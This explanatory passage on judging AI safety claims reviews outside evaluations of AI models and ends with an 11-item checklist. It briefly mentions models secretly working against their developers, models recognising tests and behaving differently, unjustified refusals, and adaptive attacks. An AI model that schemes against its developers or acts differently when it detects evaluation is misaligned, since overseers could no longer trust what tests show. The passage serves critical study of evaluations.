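Outside evidence can fill some of these gaps, though each source has limits. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure computing environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. "Double-blind" implies that the developer can't see the test questions and the evaluator can't see the model's inner workings. A developer that can't see the questions can't train on them, which removes one common reason to distrust a high score.

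But secret questions can still be unrealistic, and a grader can still misjudge the answers. The pilot also comes from Google, whose own models need outside scrutiny. The pilot will be most useful to readers if independent groups choose the tests and can publish results that Google dislikes.

Developers can also test one another's models. In 2025 OpenAI ran its internal safety evaluations on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested OpenAI's models. Competitors have the expertise and a reason to look hard for faults, though each knows the other will publish results about its rival's models. Both companies used public programming interfaces and relaxed some filters for the tests. Anthropic warns that many of its findings won't carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and safety filters.

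Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* reported that the company had begun to give a team from METR access similar to that of its employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's promotion of Anthropic's products is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that rule.

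Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This would make the reasoning behind a release easier to check, since the developer would have to state exactly what it believes and why. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings. Apollo itself tests models for developers, so it has an interest in how these arrangements turn out. Its proposal covers the risk that models secretly work against their developers, so it wouldn't help a school find out how a chatbot talks to teenagers.

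A product review may be more useful to parents than a violation rate because it is far easier to understand. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rates Claude's overall risk as "moderate" and finds meaningful safety strengths along with some risks for teenagers. But a single rating doesn't show which risks are serious, and it may not apply to other companies' products that use Claude. Anthropic has also released several models since the review came out in March 2026.

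Developers also fund some of the research that might expose their models' weaknesses. Anthropic published its guidance on wellbeing tests alongside a $5 million grant programme for independent studies of how AI affects users. The grants could support work that nobody else would fund, but readers should check whether the researchers were free to publish whatever they found.

### A checklist for reading a safety claim

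1. **What is the claim?** "Scored better", "safer" and "safe to deploy" need increasingly strong evidence. Look for the test result behind the adjective.
2. **What did the developer test?** Check the version, the safeguards, and whether the test used the bare model or the product you will use.
3. **Do the prompts resemble your use?** Look for your languages, for images or speech if you need them, and for conversations as long as yours.
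4. **How many prompts were there?** After no failures in *n* independent prompts, the true rate on similar prompts could still be about 3/*n*.
5. **What counts as a failure?** A good test counts harmful answers and unjustified refusals, and judges whole conversations as well as single replies.
6. **Who graded the answers?** If software did, look for its rate of agreement with human experts, and check whether the grader comes from the same company as the model.
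7. **What is the comparison?** Look for absolute rates, margins of error and the same earlier model in every row.
8. **How hard did the attackers try?** Look for attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and for the number of attempts or hours.
9. **Did the model recognise the test?** A rate of evaluation awareness is useful, but an estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour is better.
10. **Who else has checked?** Find out who paid them, what access they had, and whether the developer could stop them from publishing.
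11. **What result would have stopped the release?** If the developer doesn't say, you can't tell how demanding the test was.
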